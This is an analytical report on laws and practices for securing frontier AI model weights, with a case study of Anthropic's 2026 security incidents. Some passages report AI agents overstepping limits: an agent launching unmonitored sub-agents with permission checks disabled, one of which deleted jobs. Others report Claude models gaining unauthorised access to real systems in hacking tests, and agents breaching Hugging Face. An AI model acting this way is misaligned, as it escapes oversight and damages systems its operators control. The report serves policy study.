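The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Claude Opus 4 is one of these models.

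These powers depend on staff who can tell a good security argument from a bad one. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said the AI Office needed many more technical staff. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, even though they expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

### California's SB 53

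California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework and review it at least once a year. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

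This is a duty to describe security, so a company could meet it by accurately describing weak security. The company can also redact details to protect trade secrets or its defences.

Once a large developer has a framework, SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about compliance. If the framework promises two-party approval for access to weights, for example, the state can enforce that promise.

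A company takes a legal risk whenever it makes a specific promise about its security. A promise such as "We require two people to approve all access to weights" is easy to break and fairly easy to check. The company can also satisfy the duty to describe its security by writing "We apply industry-leading access controls," which is much safer for the company but tells the public almost nothing.

California also sets a high bar for reporting a theft. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. The company then has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If thieves spend six months learning to use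 a stolen model, the company may have no duty to report the theft during that time, when a warning would be most useful.

Large developers must send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so the state learns something even about models that are never sold. Those assessments need not cover theft in much detail.

In the summer of 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly amended the bill to require annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give a new auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement before passing the final bill.

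### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It required developers to describe reasonable protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. It also made the theft of weights a reportable incident if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when no one had been hurt.

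Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The amended act largely follows California's definitions, so a theft of model weights that has not yet injured anyone would probably not count as an incident.

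The amendments also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to file the required reports or makes false statements. A new permanent office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. It could learn to question a company's account of its security, but it will have no required level of security to enforce.

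### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive reports from all of them. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes these four layers of oversight at length.

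Reuters reported the first deadlines in December, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
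| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The quoted commitments don't mention the security of model weights. The controls concern a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it could help with cyberattacks and whether it breaks into other systems. They might catch a model that tries to copy itself out, but they wouldn't obviously stop a gang that bribes an engineer to steal the weights. A company could ask its auditor to examine weight security, but the quoted commitments don't require this.

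Even for the controls it covers, the accord requires the auditor to check only whether they are "operating as intended", not whether they are sufficient. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

The accord is not legally enforceable. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, legislators might eventually turn its measures into law. Amazon and Microsoft, which both host Claude on their computers, did not sign it.

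### One theft under four sets of rules

Suppose a gang copies the weights of a model sold in Europe and the United States. The developer has annual turnover of €20 billion and has signed the EU code. It discovers the theft on 1 March 2027, and nobody has yet been hurt.

| Rules | Must the developer report the theft? | What could the authorities punish? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, by 6 March | Inadequate security, with a fine of up to €600 million |
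| California | No, unless it leads to death or injury | Breaking or misdescribing its own framework, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Probably not, for the same reason | Missing reports or false statements, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | No | Nothing |

Only the EU could punish the developer for weak security as such. The Commission would have to show that the security was inadequate, and a theft alone would not prove that. If a state had used methods that no company could resist, the developer's security might have been adequate for the goal it had set. The dispute would then be whether that goal was too modest, and neither the Act nor the code contains a figure that would settle it.

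### What inspection and enforcement would add

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven US security regimes, including some in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It found that a regime needs four elements: a capable institution to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or other means of enforcement. If one is weak, fewer companies comply and security gaps are more common.

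The nuclear industry shows how the first three can fit together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission specifies the attackers that a power plant must be able to resist, in a description called the design basis threat. At least once every three years, a trained team stages a mock armed attack on the plant while inspectors watch whether the defences hold. The plant's owner doesn't choose the attacker. No AI company's weight security gets an equivalent test.

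The Department of Homeland Security inspected high-risk chemical sites and approved their security plans until July 2023, when Congress let the law that authorized this expire. Hospitals must report larger breaches of patient data to the federal government, which makes them public. They generally must report a breach even if no patient has been harmed, while an AI company in California whose weights are stolen can wait to see whether harm results.

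Mitch and colleagues describe enforcement as a way to change a company's calculation of costs and benefits. Suppose that a control costs $20 million and that inspectors have a 10% chance of catching a company that goes without it. The expected fine exceeds the cost only if the fine is more than

$20 million ÷ 0.1 = $200 million.

California's fine of $1 million per violation would be far too small, even if inspectors caught every offender. A maximum EU fine on the large developer above would be enough. The actual gap is smaller, because companies also have commercial reasons to protect their weights.

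RAND's team outlined three regimes for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create a regulator that sorts developers by risk and reviews their security plans. The regulator would require protection against attacks by states, among other things, and could send inspectors and government penetration testers. A developer that fell short would first get a plan for correcting the problem, and could later face rising penalties, public disclosure of its failure or a suspension of operations. Under this regime, someone outside the company would decide whether its security was sufficient.

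Mitch and colleagues rate this option highest for security and compliance, but it would cost developers the most. Under the other two, lighter options, the government could require certified security from companies that want federal contracts, or the industry could run its own certification scheme. Both risk setting low standards so that companies will join. The researchers think the choice should depend on how dangerous frontier models are likely to become, and that strict standards under government control may be justified if the danger is catastrophic.

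The case for government standards is strongest at SL4 and above, where private testers can't imitate the attacker. At SL3, an industry scheme could work if it used RAND's definition of the attacker instead of letting each member choose its own. Mitch and colleagues also suggest a voluntary fourth option, in which the government gives developers more access to its penetration testers and staff vetting. This wouldn't require a new regulator, and the vetting would help protect against insider threats.

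## How long does a finding of sufficient security hold?

Anyone who finds a company's security sufficient is judging its controls against the attackers and models of that day, so the finding can become false even if every control works as before. Anthropic's security team grew worried about this in early April 2026, less than eleven months after the company launched Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Security Standard. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the team had determined that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences.

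### How a finding expires

A better model makes theft more harmful and more tempting. Anthropic was concerned in April partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. A company may therefore have to defend a new model against thieves who would not have tried to steal the old one.

The number of places where a thief can try to steal the weights also grows. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed its own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as ways for customers to use Claude Opus 4.6. Versions of Claude for national security work ran on two more Amazon clouds, one for secret and one for top-secret material. Every new site needs adequate controls of its own. Anthropic's internal use of autonomous agents had also outgrown its usual ways of controlling access and monitoring activity.

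Exceptions to the rules accumulate too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary, describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and the company's monitoring did not cover them. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many jobs. The company thinks the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

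These changes multiply each other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company keeps weights at four sites, each with a 1% chance of losing them in a given year, and counts the harm from a theft as 1. A year later it has six sites, the chance at each is 1.5%, and a stolen model could do twice the harm. The expected harm is roughly

4 × 1% × 1 = 0.04 in the first year and 6 × 1.5% × 2 = 0.18 in the second.

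The risk is 4.5 times as high, although no single change looks alarming and nobody has weakened a control.

Anthropic responded in April with a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Among other things, staff set the computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The company had planned in October 2024 to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights, so that work was evidently unfinished 18 months later. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

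This is good evidence that Anthropic noticed the problem and was willing to commit resources to fixing it. It is less reassuring about the company's formal assessments, because only weeks earlier, in the February Risk Report, Anthropic had counted weight security among the safeguards that kept the risk from known biological weapons very low.

### What AI tools give an attacker

In 2025, AI seems to have helped attackers mainly by letting them try more targets. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations. Their hacking tools were fairly unsophisticated, and only a handful of the attacks succeeded.

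Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days, which is harder. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK AI Security Institute independently judged its hacking abilities a "step up" from those of other frontier models.

Real attackers had mostly not reached that level with Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious activity on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards against hacking. Even so, it concluded that attackers could work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, so it has no record of what someone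 does with an open-weight model run privately.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. According to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, the attack followed a familiar sequence: run code on a machine, gain more privileges, steal credentials, move to other systems and control them remotely. But an AI agent carried out the sequence at machine speed. A thief looking for model weights might take much the same steps.

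AI also helps defenders. The Next Web reported that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing critical software, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. But finding a flaw protects a company only after someone writes a fix and the company installs it. Safeguards on commercial models can also block defensive work. They stopped Hugging Face from using those models to analyse more than 17,000 events from the breach, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

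### A gang with some of a state's abilities

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier companies at roughly RAND's SL3, which may be too high given Anthropic's August admission about sophisticated insiders. But suppose a company did reach SL3 last year, and its controls would probably have stopped an OC3 group (about ten professionals with $1 million and several months).

The controls have not changed since. Nor has the group's size or budget, so it still belongs to OC3, because RAND defines its classes by resources. But the group now has AI tools that supply a stock of zero-days. In 2024, RAND gave an OC3 group a 20 to 40% chance of success with such a stock, and an OC4 operation, with a hundred people and $10 million, a 60 to 80% chance. Suppose that the tools raise the group from the middle of the lower range to the middle of the higher one, and that these figures apply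 to each of the two independent layers of security that SL3 requires. The group's chance of getting through both rises from

0.3² = 9% to 0.7² = 49%.

RAND's percentages describe attacks on a company with only basic protection, so this is an illustration and not a forecast. Even if the group's skills don't improve, the tools could help it by making it faster. If it can make five independent attempts in the time that one used to take, its chance of at least one success rises from 9% to about 38% (1 − 0.91⁵).

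The company's original case had several parts, and AI tools affect them differently.

| Part of the case | What it assumed | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of software defence | The group will rarely have unknown flaws for both | Fails |
| Prompt software updates | The company installs a fix before the group can exploit the flaw | Weaker, because the group needs less time |
| Monitoring, with people responding to alerts | An intruder moves at human speed | Weaker, because an AI agent moves much faster |
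| Limit on outbound data | Copying terabytes takes time, however skilled the thief | Survives unless the group can break the system that enforces the limit |
| Hardware login keys and lists of approved software | Stolen passwords and ordinary malware are not enough | Mostly survives, but a flaw in the enforcing software could defeat it |
| Approval by a second employee | The group has to deceive or recruit someone | Mostly survives, since RAND already gave OC3 its top score for tricking staff |
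| Guards and staff vetting | The group cannot storm the building or plant a spy | Survives |

The company can no longer claim that it would probably stop an OC3 group, but it does not have to start again. It could add independent layers, automate its response to alerts and check whether the outbound limit still allows enough time. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* supports keeping the surviving controls. It analyzes 70 breaches and estimates that hardware-backed login, strict control over which programs run, and blocking outbound traffic by default could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them. This is one analyst's estimate about past breaches, and these measures might not have stopped the rest.

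AI tools could also make Anthropic's 2025 standard harder to meet without any change to its wording. Anthropic excluded only the ten or so non-state groups with both state-level support and novel zero-day attacks. A gang with good AI tools might be able to build such attacks too, but it would lack state-level support, so Anthropic would still have to defend against it.

Anthropic could not easily extend the exclusion to these gangs. It excluded the strongest groups because a stolen model would add little to the harm they could already do. A gang that has merely acquired better hacking tools has no weapons scientists, so a model that helps novices make a biological weapon could greatly increase the harm the gang can do.

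### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods based on different mathematics.

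Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of US national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. Officials saw no immediate threat, but researchers expected the attacks to improve (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

The joint statement does not mention model weights. Anthropic uses cryptography to protect them, such as encrypted data and signed code, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether any of these protections depend on an affected algorithm. The two companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models but did not explain how. They also moved up the date for switching their own systems to post-quantum encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Critical systems are due to finish earlier, but the companies did not say whether these include the systems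 that hold weights.

The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. If a company's security finding relied on one of the affected algorithms, it was therefore mistaken from the start, though nobody discovered the mistake until 2026. An audit of whether the encryption was switched on and working as designed would not have revealed it. Otto concludes that a company's readiness depends on how quickly it can replace an algorithm, not on how much it trusts any one algorithm.

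### The contractor incident

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that a few contractors at outside data-labeling firms had used its models without permission. The contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and then used models outside their assigned work.

Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it led to Mythos Preview running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get the weights, customer data or access to the company's core networks. The blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs, and agrees that anyone is unlikely to have used the access for biological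 weapons.

Using a model without permission is a different kind of loss from stealing its weights.

| | Unauthorised use | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The developer | The thief |
| Can the developer end it? | Yes, by cancelling the key | No |
| What records does the developer have? | Logs of requests and answers, if it keeps them | None of what the thief does later |
| Which safeguards remain? | The model's refusals and any filters on that route | None that the thief cannot remove |
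| What does the intruder keep? | The answers | The model |

The answers can be valuable in themselves, and thezvi would worry most about distillation in this case.

The incident shows that Anthropic's own monitoring could miss an intruder for weeks on a route through a partner. It is not evidence that anyone could have stolen the weights, since the contractors never reached the systems that hold them. But if an intruder could go unnoticed for that long on a system that held weights, there would be enough time to steal them. A thief could copy out a 2-terabyte model in two weeks at only about 13 megabits per second.

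Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a similar case. It reports that a contractor's employee let a small group use the model. The group reportedly guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from a breach at the recruitment company Mercor, and kept to simple tasks, such as making websites, to avoid attention. It is unclear whether this was the incident in the Risk Report. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls the reported access a breach of Anthropic's systems. If it was the same incident, that description is too broad, because the contractors did not get into the core networks.

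In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole private information about its technology. Unlike the leak of Meta's original Llama the same year, the theft did not give anyone a working copy of a model.

Anthropic also found a longer failure on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the biological weapons filters there, along with the record of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

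This was a failure of product safeguards rather than weight security, but it undermined a formal judgment. Anthropic acknowledged that its February Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. It also thought the discovery made it more likely that it had missed similar problems. That is a reason to be less confident in its other findings, including those on weight security.

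### When should a company judge again?

A company can reassess its security on a fixed date, when it has a new model, or after something goes wrong. Anthropic's policies have used several of these triggers, and each can miss important changes.

| Trigger | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Annual re-approval (2025 policy) | Slow drift, such as old exceptions | Anything that becomes dangerous within the year |
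| Risk Report every three to six months (2026 policy) | Drift over a few months | Changes after the report's cut-off date, and systems that nobody thinks to include |
| Release of a new model | A rise in the harm a thief could do | Models used only internally, new hosting sites and better attackers |
| Incident | A failure that somebody notices | A theft that nobody notices |

The 2025 policy required Anthropic to revisit and re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards "at least annually", but called for a full test of a model's abilities once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. The company could therefore learn twice that its models had become more dangerous before it had to reconsider whether its safeguards were still good enough. The first re-approval for Claude Opus 4 would have been due around May 2026, but Anthropic replaced the policy that February.

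Risk Reports are more frequent, but they are still snapshots. Since July 2026, Anthropic has been able to assess risks as of a chosen date before publication. The August report, published on the 14th, covered the period to 15 July. If the next report took the full six months, a change on 16 July might not appear in a report until mid-February 2027. Anthropic can include later events, as it did with the UK AI Security Institute's tests in late July. Frequent reviews also miss problems in places they don't cover. The failure on the contractor platforms had already existed for nine months when Anthropic published its February report.

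Reassessing security only when a model is released misses the period before release, when a new model may be most valuable to a thief. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement. Model 2 may never be released, although Axios reported that Anthropic's staff use it heavily. A release by another company can matter just as much. If a rival launches a model that is better at finding software flaws, Anthropic's defences may become inadequate even though Claude has not changed.

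Incidents can provide evidence that scheduled reviews cannot, but only if someone detects them. In several incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The earliest was in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A company that relies on its own monitoring to detect incidents may therefore respond too late, and one company's disclosure can prompt another to check its own systems.

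Anthropic's most substantial reassessment, in April, did not depend on any of these triggers. By its own account, the security team acted because it saw where the use of AI agents was heading. A company could make such reassessments less dependent on alert staff by writing down the assumptions behind each finding and reassessing security when one of them fails. For example, a finding might assume that no criminal group has a ready supply of zero-days, that only 50 accounts have standing access to the weights, that three partners host the model, and that the company can stop a theft within a day. Someone would have to track each assumption, and a fourth partner or a slow response in an exercise would reopen the finding.

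The 2025 policy already had a rule of this kind for misuse through the product. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that risk was still within the accepted range, and to review that evidence regularly. For weight security, the policy required only plans for revising the analysis of likely attackers. With a list of assumptions, Anthropic would have known which findings to reopen once researchers discovered the cryptographic weaknesses, though the list would not have revealed the weaknesses themselves.
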